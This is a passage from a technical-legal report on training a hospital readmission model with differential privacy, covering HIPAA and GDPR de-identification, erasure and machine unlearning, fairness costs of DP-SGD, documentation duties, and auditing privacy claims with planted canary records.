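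The expert can now estimate how sure each kind of recipient already is that a particular person was in the training data, and calculate the most that the weights could add. If a recipient starts at 10%, the limit is

2.718 × 0.10 / (0.90 + 2.718 × 0.10) ≈ 23%

| Recipient (invented) | Belief before | Limit at epsilon 0.1 | Limit at epsilon 1 | Limit at epsilon 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's analyst who knows only that the hospitals serve ten million people | 2% | 2.2% | 5.3% | 13% |
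| Clinic doctor whose patient used to live near one of the hospitals | 10% | 10.9% | 23% | 45% |
| Acquaintance who knows the patient was seriously ill | 50% | 52.5% | 73% | 88% |

Epsilon limits only the change in belief, so the expert has to justify the starting figures separately. The first comes from dividing 200,000 patients by ten million people. HHS describes a similar use of census statistics to estimate how many people share a patient's characteristics. The other two are judgements, and the expert should document the reasons for them.

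If a recipient knows that a person was in the data and wants to learn her diagnosis, the limit is looser, because the factor is e^(2ε). At an epsilon of 1, a 10% belief that she has a certain disease could rise to 45%.

If the group also publishes statistics from the same records, the expert must check that nobody can combine the releases to identify a patient. HHS accepts a technical proof of this, and the composition rule can supply the privacy part.

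### Whether 23% is "very small"

This calculation is relevant to de-identification because becoming sure that someone was in the hospital group's data means learning protected information about her. HHS treats an indication that a named person was treated at a certain clinic as PHI, and it counts the inference of sensitive knowledge among the routes an expert should consider. The calculation is relevant even though membership inference starts with a name and there may be no record to find, while re-identification usually starts with an anonymous record and finds the name that belongs to it.

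An expert could reasonably accept 23%. The figure is an upper limit for an attacker who knows every other patient's data, and even the leakiest method that an epsilon of 1 allows would raise the doctor's belief that high only about 32% of the time. The other 68% of the time, the doctor's belief would fall to about 4%. Anyone who acted on a belief of 23% would be wrong about three times out of four. Experts may also have accepted similar odds for tables. With k-anonymity and a k of 5, a recipient who knows that a patient is in the table has a one in five chance of picking her row.

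Still, few people would call 23% "very small" in ordinary speech, and 13 of those percentage points could come from the weights. The comparison with k-anonymity is also imperfect, because picking the wrong row in a table may reveal nothing true about a patient, whereas the fact that she is in the training data can itself be sensitive. If the group had trained a model only on patients of its HIV clinics, a doctor who was 23% sure that someone was in the data would be at least 23% sure that she had HIV. An employer or relative with the same belief could treat her badly without being certain.

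The starting belief matters more than usual for such a model. At an epsilon of 1, a stranger who starts at one in a thousand could raise that estimate to at most 0.27%. Someone who knows that the patient takes an unusual combination of medicines might start at 10% or more. An expert could reasonably leave such people out of the analysis if the model stays on a locked server at one vendor, but not if anyone can download the weights.

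For the general readmission model, an epsilon of 1 per patient could support a finding of very small risk if the vendor's staff are the only anticipated recipients. Their belief could rise from 2% to at most 5.3%, and only if they had knowledge they almost certainly lack. The finding is hard to defend for the doctor, whose belief could reach 23%, unless tests show that a realistic attack falls well short of that limit. For a model trained only on people with a stigmatised disease, an epsilon near 0.1 would be much easier to justify, because it would keep even the doctor's belief below 11%.

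HHS also allows the expert to consider an agreement that limits who may use the data or forbids attempts to identify patients, but the agreement can't replace the risk assessment.

### Evidence from private medical models

Medical models often need a larger epsilon to be useful. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) compared ways of training a model to assign diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. They used the 50 most common codes and 44,778 summaries from MIMIC-III, a database of de-identified intensive-care records. Every final model had a billion parameters.

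They measured accuracy with the micro-F1 score, which combines the share of assigned codes that are correct with the share of true codes the model finds, and has a maximum of 1. To measure privacy, they trained an attack to distinguish 5,586 summaries in the training data from 5,586 others. The attack's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random training summary above a random summary from outside the training data, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

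| Epsilon (delta = 10^-5) | Best private method | Micro-F1 | Wrong decisions per 50 codes | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Direct DP-SGD | 0.26 | 17 | 0.51 |
| 4 | Distillation | 0.29 | 14 | 0.49 |
| 6 | Distillation | 0.33 | 11 | 0.50 |
| No guarantee | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.52 | 5 | 0.57 |

In distillation, two larger models trained with DP-SGD teach a smaller one, which is never trained on real summaries. Each teacher uses half the epsilon. This method gave the best accuracy at epsilons of 4 and 6, but at 2 the teachers had too little privacy budget to learn well. A model trained on synthetic summaries alone scored about 0.22 at every epsilon, so a hospital can't rely on synthetic notes alone to recover a model's accuracy.

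An expert should be careful with the attack results, because the attack was probably too weak to show much about the private models. It reached an AUC of only 0.57 even against the model without a guarantee. The guarantee alone would allow an AUC of 0.88 at an epsilon of 2 and 0.998 at an epsilon of 6, far above anything the attack achieved. The guarantee also covers individual summaries rather than patients, because Dufour and Duncan clipped the gradient of each example separately. Their delta is almost half of one divided by the number of summaries, and it should be far smaller.

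Other medical studies also found that attacks stop improving well before the theoretical limit. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models* (2026) reports three membership attacks on models trained with differential privacy across several data holders. All three did worse than they did against a non-private model, but reducing epsilon from 3 to 1 did not consistently weaken them further. At a false positive rate of 1%, that reduction lowers the largest possible true positive rate from 20% to 2.7%. The smaller epsilon therefore mainly protects against better attacks than the three in the study, which is a good reason to use it when a vendor will keep the weights for years.

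*Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) goes further and treats failed attacks as a reason to accept a larger epsilon. Its researchers produced synthetic behavioural health data for public release and attacked eight records that outsiders could link to other data. The attack failed at an epsilon of 10, so they called 5 a fairly conservative choice. Eight targets and one kind of attack are weak evidence for that. If 30% of people in a dataset were exposed, a random sample of eight would miss all of them about 6% of the time. The researchers chose these eight because they were easy to link, which makes the test more informative than a random sample would, but it doesn't show that a stronger attack would fail.

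Some researchers give membership in a model's training data less weight than HIPAA does. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) tested large models of patients' health records and found no clear separation between members and non-members. It argues that detecting membership isn't by itself a privacy risk, especially if the training data was de-identified, but acknowledges that a successful attack could reveal where someone received care. Under HHS's definition, that fact about a named person is PHI, so an expert can't dismiss a successful membership attack so easily.

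HHS lists the removal of risky records among the methods an expert may use, so a developer might delete the most exposed patients before training in order to keep a larger epsilon. That could make the model less useful. In *An Analytical Approach to Privacy and Performance Trade-Offs in Healthcare Data Sharing*, the patients who were vulnerable to attack also had sepsis more often, so a model trained to predict sepsis without their records could miss cases.

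A simpler model may be a better remedy. Knolle and colleagues tested models trained on emergency department records without differential privacy. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had detectably memorised 93.5% of its training records, compared with 3.6% for a neural network and 0.8% for logistic regression. The hospital group could therefore greatly reduce its exposure by choosing logistic regression before it adds any noise. It would still need the noise, because 0.8% of a million admission records is about 8,000, and the expert has to consider the most vulnerable patients among them.

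## Erasure, access and accuracy after training

Patients keep their rights over their data after the hospital group trains its model. The GDPR lets a patient see her data, correct it, have it erased and object to its use. HIPAA lets her see her records and ask for amendments, but gives her no right to have them deleted. These rights apply to the stored records, and could also apply to the model's weights, but only if the weights still contain personal data or PHI.

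### What a patient can demand

| Right | Stored records | Weights that aren't anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR access | A copy, with the purposes and recipients | In principle, whatever the group can extract about her |
| GDPR rectification | Correction of errors | Rarely matters |
| GDPR erasure | Deletion, with exceptions | Could require retraining or unlearning |
| GDPR objection | An end to the use, unless the group has compelling grounds | Could require the same |
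| HIPAA access | A copy of records used for decisions about her | Unlikely to apply |
| HIPAA amendment | Correction, unless the record is accurate and complete | Unlikely to apply |

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, as Hoofnagle and colleagues quote it, guarantees access and rectification but doesn't mention erasure. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, a patient needs a ground for erasure, such as withdrawn consent, a successful objection or unlawful processing. She usually can't have her treatment file erased, because the law requires the hospital to keep it, but she can more easily get the training copy erased. If the group relied on her consent, she can withdraw it, although that doesn't make the earlier training unlawful. If it relied on a public task or legitimate interests, she has to object first.

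A research project may refuse an erasure request if erasure would seriously impair the research. That refusal is hard to justify for a single patient when the model was trained with differential privacy, because the training is designed to make the model depend very little on any one patient.

HIPAA's rights of access and amendment cover medical and billing records, and other records that staff use to make decisions about individuals. They would cover a readmission score in a patient's chart, but probably not the copy of her records used to train the model. A patient who revokes her authorisation can keep her records out of the next training run, but revocation doesn't undo training the hospital has already done in reliance on it.

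Correcting an error rarely requires changing the model's weights. If a patient's chart wrongly lists diabetes, correcting the chart also corrects the input for the model's next prediction about that patient. Erasure and objection are harder because they may require the group to remove the patient's influence from a model it has already trained.

### The case for leaving a private model alone

Researchers call this removal machine unlearning. The usual standard compares the treated model with one retrained from scratch without the deleted records. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the formal version. Let A be the training algorithm, D the full dataset, S the records to delete, and U the removal procedure. For every set R of possible weights,

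Pr(U(A(D)) ∈ R) ≤ e^ε × Pr(A(D without S) ∈ R) + δ

and the same holds with the two models swapped. If S is one unit of privacy and U does nothing, this is the definition of differential privacy. A differentially private model therefore meets the standard for a single deletion before anyone asks for one.

Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026) call this passive unlearning in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*. It needs no work when a deletion request arrives, and it avoids releasing a second model, which an attacker could compare with the first to learn about the deleted data.

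How closely the model resembles one trained without a given patient's data depends on epsilon and on the unit the guarantee protects. With an epsilon of 0.1 per patient and a negligible delta, the resemblance is close. With an epsilon of 2 per patient, it is much looser. The group's present guarantee covers only one admission, so it establishes no useful resemblance for a patient with five.

Even perfect removal takes out only what the model learned from the patient's own data, so a model retrained without her can still predict her risk from what it learned about others. Triantafillou and colleagues call this kind of removal "untraining" and would reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. A patient who objects to being scored at all needs the group to stop scoring her, because changing the training data would not stop it.

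The argument is also less useful legally than it seems. If epsilon is small enough to make the weights anonymous, the right to erasure doesn't apply to them. With a larger epsilon, outsiders may still be able to learn something about the patient, so a regulator has little reason to treat her data as erased. The argument is most useful when the weights are personal data because of other people, as the group's may be because of its frequent patients. If a patient who had been admitted only once asked for erasure, the group could make a good case that the weights contain no personal data about her.

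None of this applies to the raw data. When a patient is entitled to erasure, the group has to delete her rows from the training copy and any saved gradients, and leave her data out of the next training run.

### When many patients leave together

Suppose the group had trained with an epsilon of 0.1 and a delta of 10^-7 per patient, and 2,000 patients withdraw after a patients' association urges its members to leave. By the group formula, their combined epsilon is 200, and the combined delta passes 1 at the 139th patient. The bound then gives no information about whether the model resembles one trained without those 2,000 patients.

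A developer can plan for mass withdrawals by making each person's epsilon much smaller, at a cost in accuracy. For a broad class of simple models, Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, prove that the largest number of people who can leave, if the developer stores nothing about the training data except the model, is proportional to

n × ε × α / √(d × log(1/δ))

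Here n is the number of people in the data, d is the number of parameters and α is the extra error the developer will accept. Epsilon and delta apply to everyone who withdraws, as a group. With 200,000 patients, an epsilon of 1, a delta of 10^-7 and an α of 0.05 on the theorem's scale, the formula gives about 350 withdrawals for a model with 50 parameters and two or three for a model with a million. These figures are rough because the theorem doesn't specify a constant factor, but they suggest that a large model can't handle 2,000 withdrawals this way.

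Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* that a joint comparison is unnecessary when people leave independently. Each person can instead compare the model with the one that would exist if she alone had never taken part. Differential privacy gives every patient a guarantee under this comparison, however many others leave. This fits the GDPR fairly well, because the right to erasure belongs to individuals. It is less satisfactory if the 2,000 who left were the only patients with a certain disease. Removing any one of them would change the model very little, but everything it learned about the disease came from them.

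Benarroch and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer treats linked deletions as independent. They planted a user with 16 identical copies of a mislabelled image, then deleted that user with their own unlearning method. After a single deletion request, an attack designed to detect whether the user had ever been in the data reached an AUC of 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing. After eight separate requests for parts of the same user's data, the AUC reached 0.74, well above the limit guaranteed for one request. For an ordinary user, it stayed within that limit. A patient treated at three of the group's hospitals should therefore have all her admissions deleted as one request, even if each site keeps its own files.

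### Retraining, unlearning and prevention

Benarroch and colleagues compared the main options on images of handwritten digits from 2,480 writers, deleting the data of 100 writers one after another. The approximate method adjusts the existing model with a few noisy training steps on the remaining data. Both this method and private training guaranteed an epsilon of 0.5 for each deleted writer.

| Method | Accuracy before deletions | Accuracy with deletions | Training steps per deletion |
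|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 88.4% | 88.3% | 200 |
| Approximate unlearning, slower | 88.4% | 87.4% | 51 |
| Approximate unlearning, faster | 88.4% | 81.0% | 5 |
| Private training, at most 34 images per writer | 79.6% | 79.6% | 0 |
| Private training, all images | 76.6% | 76.6% | 0 |

Private training is the only option that protects people who never ask for deletion, though it looks worst here. The others start from a model with no privacy guarantee. The approximate method's guarantee assumes that the developer withdraws the old model whenever it publishes a new one. Benarroch and colleagues proved that guarantee for simple models such as logistic regression, not for deep networks.

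Heinzler and colleagues explain why unlearning can be more accurate than differential privacy. Suppose a hospital publishes the median length of stay, which can range from 0 to 365 days. Differential privacy has to add enough noise for the worst possible dataset, in which half the patients stayed 0 days and half stayed 365, so deleting one patient's record could move the median by months. Unlearning only has to hide whose records were deleted. If nearly all the remaining patients stayed about four days, deleting one record hardly moves the median, and a little noise is enough. But the amount of noise then depends on the remaining patients' data and can reveal something about them, so this method doesn't satisfy differential privacy.

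For larger networks, approximate unlearning can save a lot of time. *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (2026) reports a method that took 461 seconds to handle eight requests to delete 1,000 images each, while repeated retraining took 9,854 seconds. A second version of the method took longer than retraining. However, *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) found that many recent methods did not adequately protect the deleted records, and that some increased the risk to the remaining records.

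Full retraining can also expose people whose records remain. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a median. If five patients stayed in hospital for 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 days, the median is 5. If the patient who stayed 8 days has her data deleted, the hospital, under a common convention, publishes the lower of the two middle values, revealing another patient's stay of 3 days. The paper also constructs a task that is safe to perform once with differential privacy, but in which an attacker who controls a few records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by deleting them one at a time. A hospital's patients are unlikely to mount that attack, but a vendor that receives every new version of a model can compare the versions.

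Retraining with differential privacy limits what such a comparison reveals, but each run uses more of the remaining patients' privacy budget and so weakens their protection. The GDPR generally gives the group a month to tell a patient what it has done about her request, so the group might retrain monthly. With an epsilon of 2 per patient in each run, patients who stayed all year would have a total epsilon of 24 by simple addition, or about 7.9 if each run behaved like a single Gaussian mechanism.

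Two other proposals deal with the data itself. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) protects the data before training, so that once the developer unlearns a person's data, the model has a formal privacy guarantee for that person. Most unlearning methods need the records that a person wants erased. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) instead uses information saved during the original training, so the developer can delete the records at once. The group would have to check that the saved information isn't itself personal data.

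### A request that arrives after release

Brännvall and colleagues describe a company that tests its model with membership inference, finds no significant leakage and releases it. A person in the training data then withdraws her consent and asks for erasure. The test covered many records together, so it reveals little about her. If the company has since deleted the training data, it also can't compare models trained with and without her record.

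The hospital group might receive the erasure request after fifty clinics have the weights. If the weights are personal data that the group has to erase, Article 19 requires it to tell the vendor about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The group can send out a retrained model, but it can't be sure that every clinic destroys the old one. Anyone who keeps both can compare them and may learn more about the patient than the old model alone revealed.

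After the group releases the weights, the most reliable protection is whatever it did beforehand. Brännvall and colleagues leave open whether training preventively and then testing is better than unlearning later and testing again, and whether either would satisfy a duty to erase. The EDPB's anonymisation draft expressly offers no guidance on laws that require erasing the original data. Differential privacy has a practical advantage here because its guarantee for a patient still holds after the group deletes the training copy of her data, whereas nobody can repeat an attack test without that data. The group should also require the vendor by contract to install replacement models and destroy old versions by a fixed deadline.

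### Why private training costs small groups most

Suppose 1% of patients have a rare disease, so a batch of 1,000 records contains about ten of theirs. The model predicts these records badly at first, so their gradients are large and DP-SGD clips them heavily. With a clipping limit of 1, those patients can contribute at most 10 to the sum of the gradients, while the others can contribute up to 990. DP-SGD adds the same noise to both contributions, so the noise can easily obscure what the model would have learned about the rare disease.

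Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed this with handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500. An ordinary model still recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. Accuracy on 8s fell to 93% with clipping alone, and to 77% with clipping and noise at an epsilon of 6.23, while the model with both recognised 98% of 2s. They found similar gaps for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English. Rarity wasn't the only factor, since their private model did well on photographs of reptiles, which were also fairly rare.

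Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020), in *Chasing Your Long Tails*, examined the same question in hospital data, predicting deaths in intensive care from 21,877 patient stays. With logistic regression, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.60 at an epsilon of 3.54. Standard fairness measures showed no significant new gap between ethnic groups, probably because the model had become so poor for everyone. In a finer analysis, Black patients' training data had lost much of its helpful influence on predictions for other Black patients. Their chest X-ray model did no better than guessing even at an epsilon of 174,000, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee, so some of the accuracy loss may have come from poor training settings.

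In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested whether better settings stop DP-SGD from widening accuracy gaps between groups. They trained models on six datasets at an epsilon of 5, and DP-SGD significantly widened the gap on four. Tuning the settings for private training narrowed the gap on three datasets but removed the added disparity on only one, and the tuning uses some of the privacy budget. The results also depended on the measure, since on one income dataset, the gap widened in accuracy but not in AUC.

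Demelius and colleagues also tested DPSGD-Global-Adapt, which scales all gradients by the same factor instead of shortening only the long ones. After tuning, its accuracy gap was smaller than ordinary DP-SGD's on two of the six datasets. Other researchers have proposed a separate clipping limit for each group, but this requires data on who belongs to which group. If the groups are ethnic, the GDPR treats that data as sensitive and requires an Article 9 exception for it. Counting rare patients several times doesn't work, because each of them could then influence the model more than the guarantee allows.

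A theoretical analysis, *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), traces the gaps to clipping, unequal group sizes and differences in how strongly each group's features show up in the data. Some of these causes lie in the data, which may explain why no change to the algorithm works everywhere. DP-SGD can also protect some groups better than others in practice. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) presents a variant that makes the privacy risks more equal, but it slightly reduces accuracy and does not remove existing unfairness in the predictions.

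### Whether a noisy prediction breaks the law

The GDPR's accuracy principle applies to personal data, which includes a readmission score for an identified patient but not the noise in anonymous model weights. A score of 30% estimates how often similar patients return, so it is sound if about 30 in every 100 patients with that score are readmitted, even if this patient is not. A differentially private model may separate high-risk from low-risk patients less sharply and still meet this standard. The scores would be inaccurate for their purpose if patients from one group who were scored at 10% returned 25% of the time. Staff would also create an inaccurate record if they wrote in the chart that a patient with a high score will return.

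The GDPR doesn't define fairness. Recital 71 calls on controllers who profile people to use suitable statistical procedures, minimise errors and prevent discriminatory effects. It doesn't require equal accuracy for every group, which few models achieve even without added noise. HIPAA has no comparable fairness principle, and its right of amendment covers the contents of a patient's record, not a model's performance.

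Whether a gap is unfair depends on its size, its consequences and what the controller could have done about it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ordinary model catches 70 of every 100 readmissions among most patients and 66 among patients with sickle cell disease, while the private model catches 67 and 40. Patients with sickle cell disease would miss many of the follow-up calls that others receive, and most people with the disease in Europe and the US have African ancestry. The controller would struggle to defend using the private model alone to decide whom to call. It could try a simpler model, change the training settings or accept a larger epsilon. It could also have nurses call every patient with the disease, whatever their score, which uses no privacy budget and doesn't depend on a technical remedy that has worked on only some datasets.

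## Showing that the guarantee holds: accountability, records and audits

Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes a controller responsible for following the principles in Article 5 and for being able to show that it does. If a regulator asks why the hospital group treats its weights as anonymous, the group has to produce the evidence, and the regulator doesn't first have to show that someone could identify a patient. HIPAA places a similar burden on the US sites. After an impermissible disclosure of PHI, they must notify the patients unless they can show a low probability that the disclosure compromised the information.

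A differential privacy proof is only part of this evidence. It shows that a training algorithm, run with certain settings, has a certain epsilon and delta, but not that the group's program follows the algorithm or that the epsilon is small enough for these patients. NIST's 2025 guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees, SP 800-226, present the problem as a pyramid in which each level depends on the ones below it. Epsilon and the unit of privacy are at the top. Below them are factors that can undermine the guarantee, such as poor security, and at the bottom is the way the organisation collected the data.

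### Records to keep

Paragraph 41 of the EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines tells controllers to document the anonymisation process, including the tests, and to keep the documentation after the process ends. The documentation should show that the process complied with the GDPR and that the anonymisation works. Opinion 28/2024 is more specific about AI models, asking for the impact assessment, the data protection officer's advice, the threats the developer considered, and reports on who tested the model, when, how and to what extent.

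Under HIPAA, an expert who finds that the weights are de-identified must document the methods and results. The Privacy and Security Rules require organisations to keep mandatory documentation for six years from its creation or from when it was last in effect, whichever is later. The GDPR sets no fixed period. Since the vendor may use the weights for longer than six years, the group should keep its records for as long as anyone uses the model.

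| Record | What the hospital group should write down |
|---|---|
| Privacy parameters | Why it chose this epsilon, delta and unit of privacy, and what it rejected |
| Budget ledger | Every release from the same records, with its epsilon, delta and the running total |
| Impact assessment | Why the project needs the data, the risks to patients, and the measures against them |
| Code and sampling | The exact version of the training program, how it forms batches, and what the privacy accountant assumes |
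| Tests | The attack, the records it targeted, the results and their uncertainty |
| Release approval | Who approved the release, for which recipients, and what would require a new assessment |

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment for large-scale processing of health data, and the group has to complete it before training starts. If the assessment shows a high risk that the group can't reduce, the group must also consult the data protection authority before training.

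The ledger is simple to keep, but it is accurate only if every release is recorded. Suppose the group sets a total epsilon of 2 per patient, uses 1.2 on the first model and 0.1 on published statistics, and has 0.7 left for retraining. If an analyst then publishes another table from the same records without recording it, every later total in the ledger is wrong.

The general project file shouldn't include the random seed, the number from which a program generates all its random choices. Engineers often save the seed so that they can repeat a run exactly, but anyone who has it may be able to regenerate the noise and subtract it. The group should destroy the seed after training or guard it as closely as the patients' records.

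The approval should also specify what the group will call the weights in public. In paragraph 40 of its draft, the EDPB tells controllers not to use words such as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable. Under paragraph 42, a security incident can require a new assessment, particularly if anonymity depended on keeping something secret. If a thief stole the group's training extract, the differential privacy guarantee would still hold, because it already allows for an attacker who knows the other records. But the group could no longer argue that realistic attackers lack those records.

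### Justifying epsilon

No data protection authority has set a value for epsilon, so the group needs its own reasons. It can start from the harm it wants to prevent. If a recipient begins with a belief p that someone was in the training data, and the group wants to keep that belief below q, then with a negligible delta

ε = ln( q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)) )

Epsilon can be at most 1.7 per patient to keep the vendor's analyst, who starts at 2%, below 10%, and at most 0.8 to keep a clinic doctor who starts at 10% below 20%. If both will have the model, the group has to use 0.8.

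The group should then test whether a model trained at an epsilon of 0.8 is good enough. If it isn't, the group could choose a simpler model or keep the weights away from the clinics. It could also accept a larger epsilon, but then it has to explain why it is acceptable for a doctor to become more than 20% sure. A file that only compares the model's accuracy at several values of epsilon is evidence that the model is useful, but not that patients are safe.

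The choice of privacy unit also needs to be justified. Training software commonly treats each row of a table as one unit, which may be how the hospital group ended up with a guarantee per admission, but that doesn't justify the choice. Counting how many patients had one admission, two admissions and so on would have revealed the problem before training, since the group's guarantee gives no meaningful protection to anyone with nine or more.

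### When the program doesn't match the proof

The usual proof for DP-SGD assumes that the program puts each record into each batch independently at random. Most programs instead shuffle the dataset, cut it into batches of equal size and go through them in order, because fetching random records from a large dataset is slow and computers handle equal batches more efficiently. Many developers then calculate epsilon as if they had sampled records independently.

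Shuffling gives an attacker more information than the privacy calculation allows for. The calculation is based on random sampling, in which a particular admission may enter several batches or none, and it counts that uncertainty as protection at every step. Shuffling puts the admission in exactly one batch in each pass through the data. Because the batches have a fixed size, an attacker who knows the other records can also use the other batches to work out which batch held the admission.

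Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, calculated the difference for one pass of 10,000 batches at a delta of 10^-6:

| Noise, as a multiple of the clipping limit | Epsilon with random sampling | Epsilon with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.994 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

In the first row, a developer who shuffled the records would report an epsilon of about 2, which allows a factor of 7, but the true factor is about 60,000. Shuffling was hardly better than taking the records in a fixed order, which has an epsilon of about 10.997. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) also reports substantial gaps over several passes.

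These calculations assume the worst possible records and an attacker who sees every noisy sum. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) measured leakage from real training runs. They trained a small image classifier on pictures of clothing, with shuffled batches and a claimed epsilon of 1. The measured epsilon was at least 3.46 with batches of 100. With batches of 1,000 it was 0.96, which is consistent with the claim. Against their strongest attacker, some models' leakage reached about four times the claimed epsilon.

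Some programs shuffle only part of the data at a time, and others form the batches first and then shuffle their order. Both shortcuts widened the gap between the claimed and measured epsilon. With a claimed epsilon of 0.1, the measured values were 0.29 and 1.00. Annamalai and colleagues examined public code repositories for non-private training and found these shortcuts in 2.6% of them. They acknowledge that the gaps often appear only with small batches and fairly strong attackers, but point out that differential privacy is supposed to hold for all settings and against the worst case.

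The hospital group also uses batches of about 1,000, but the result of 0.96 offers little reassurance. The group has a million records, so each pass has about 1,000 batches. The credit for random sampling grows with the number of batches in a pass, and so can the error if the program shuffles the records instead of sampling them at random.

If the group finds that its program shuffles, it can switch to real random sampling. *Scalable DP-SGD* offers a way to do this that spreads the work over many machines. The group can also keep shuffling and calculate the guarantee without counting any privacy gain from it. Chua and colleagues show that shuffling is never less private than a fixed order, in which each admission enters one noisy sum per pass, so the group could treat each pass as a single Gaussian mechanism. An epsilon of 2 at a delta of 10^-7 would then require noise of about 2.4 times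 the clipping limit for one pass, and 7.7 times for ten.

Other mistakes can be just as serious. A program might clip the average gradient of a batch instead of each record's gradient. With batches of 1,000, one extreme record could move the average up to 2,000 times as far as the noise allows for. An engineer might calculate the patients' average age from the raw records and store it with the model, though the guarantee wouldn't cover it. NIST also warns that the way computers round decimal numbers can weaken the noise. None of these mistakes changes the reported epsilon, because the accountant calculates it from the intended settings.

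### Auditing with planted records

An auditor can catch many of these errors by planting invented records, which researchers call canaries, and testing whether the model reveals them. Suppose she invents an admission that resembles no real one, such as a 19-year-old with dementia who has a hip replacement and returns the next day. She runs the group's training program 20,000 times and includes the canary in half the runs. After each run, she enters the canary's details into the finished model. A model trained on the canary should tend to predict a higher risk of readmission, so she flags every run whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold she set in advance.

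Suppose she flags 500 of the 10,000 runs with the canary and 10 of the 10,000 without it. The true positive rate is 5% and the false positive rate is 0.1%. The limit on membership inference, rearranged, gives

ε ≥ ln( (true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate ) = ln(0.05 / 0.001) ≈ 3.9

With the claimed epsilon of 2, she should have been able to flag, on average, at most about 74 of the runs with the canary.

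Part of the difference could be luck. Annamalai and colleagues allow for this by replacing each rate with the less favourable end of its confidence interval. Here the true positive rate could be as low as 4.6% and the false positive rate as high as 0.18%. Epsilon is therefore at least 3.2 with 95% confidence, so the claim of 2 is false. With only 1,000 runs of each kind, the same rates would have given a lower limit of 1.9, and the auditor couldn't have rejected the claim.

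Running the program 20,000 times is realistic for a logistic regression but not for a large language model. An auditor can instead plant many canaries in a single run. Annamalai and colleagues avoid this method because it underestimates the true leakage by too much, but it may still expose a serious error.

The auditor doesn't need any patients' records, because a differential privacy guarantee has to hold for every dataset and a violation on invented data disproves it. But she needs the program the group actually used, including the part that forms the batches. Her canary also has to match the unit of privacy. She can test the group's present per-admission claim by planting one admission, but to test a per-patient guarantee she would have to plant all the admissions of one invented patient.

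### What a clean test leaves possible

An audit can disprove a claimed epsilon but can't confirm it, so a low result may prove little. Earlier audits of DP-SGD had come within about 30% of the proved epsilon in several settings. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) added a filter that removes records that look like outliers during training, as canaries usually do. The filter judges each record using a model trained with differential privacy, and takes account of the other records only through that model, so the original proof still applies and the proved epsilon stays the same. With the filter, a broad set of audits measured an epsilon of about zero, and the model lost almost no accuracy.

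Modi and colleagues present the filter as a defence. They say either the filtered training really leaks less than the proof allows or existing audits miss some of the leakage. A regulator couldn't tell which from the audit results. A developer who knew what canaries look like could also remove them just to pass the audit, so the group's records should describe any filtering. If the outliers are real patients with rare diseases, filtering also means the model learns less about them.

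Attacks on real patients' records run into a limit of sample size. Suppose the group attacks its model to learn something about 1,000 randomly chosen patients, and every attempt fails. If the attack works against a share r of all patients, the chance of 1,000 failures is

(1 − r)^1000

This chance falls below 5% only when r is above about 0.3%, so the result is compatible with an attack that works against 600 of the group's 200,000 patients. Under the EDPB's draft, even one exposed patient could prevent the weights from being anonymous. To lower this limit from 600 patients to ten, the group would have to attack about 52,000 patients without succeeding once. It would learn more by starting with the patients most likely to be exposed, such as those with rare diseases or many admissions. Even testing every patient would show only that this particular attack fails.

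### Treating tests as measurements

Brännvall and colleagues propose that organisations validate re-identification tests the way other fields validate measuring methods. A manufacturer of a blood test has to know the smallest amount of a substance the test can detect. Likewise, anyone who uses a failed attack as evidence should know the smallest leakage the attack could have detected (its detection limit), whether it tends to overstate or understate leakage (its bias), and how uncertain the result is.

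They give the example of a test with a false positive rate of 0.1%. If the group ran it on 1,000 of its training records, it should expect about one flag even from a model that leaked nothing. The group would need at least four flags to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. To have a 95% probability of seeing that many, the model would have to expose about 7 patients in every 1,000, or roughly 1,400 of the group's patients, so the test could easily miss a smaller leak.

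Testers validate a method by applying it to cases where they already know the answer. The group could train a reference model on invented patients and deliberately make it memorise some of them. If the attack found only 40% of the memorised patients, the earlier result of no successes among 1,000 real patients would be compatible with about 1,500 exposed patients instead of 600. This estimate assumes that real leaks are as easy to find as the planted ones, and it could be biased if they are not. A test can also understate the risk if the records it covers are more typical than those of the patients most at risk.

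Brännvall and colleagues recommend that testers fix the protocol in advance and be independent enough of whoever decides on the release. The test report should describe the assumed attacker and how the testers validated the method. It should also give separate results for the most vulnerable records, because an average can hide them, and list developments that would call for a new assessment, such as a stronger attack. Canary audits need validation too, because a weak audit can miss a faulty program.

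The best time to test is before release, while the group still has the training copy. Attacking the model to test it counts as processing patients' data. Brännvall and colleagues read the EDPB's draft as letting the legal basis for anonymisation cover this processing, because the draft treats testing as part of anonymisation.

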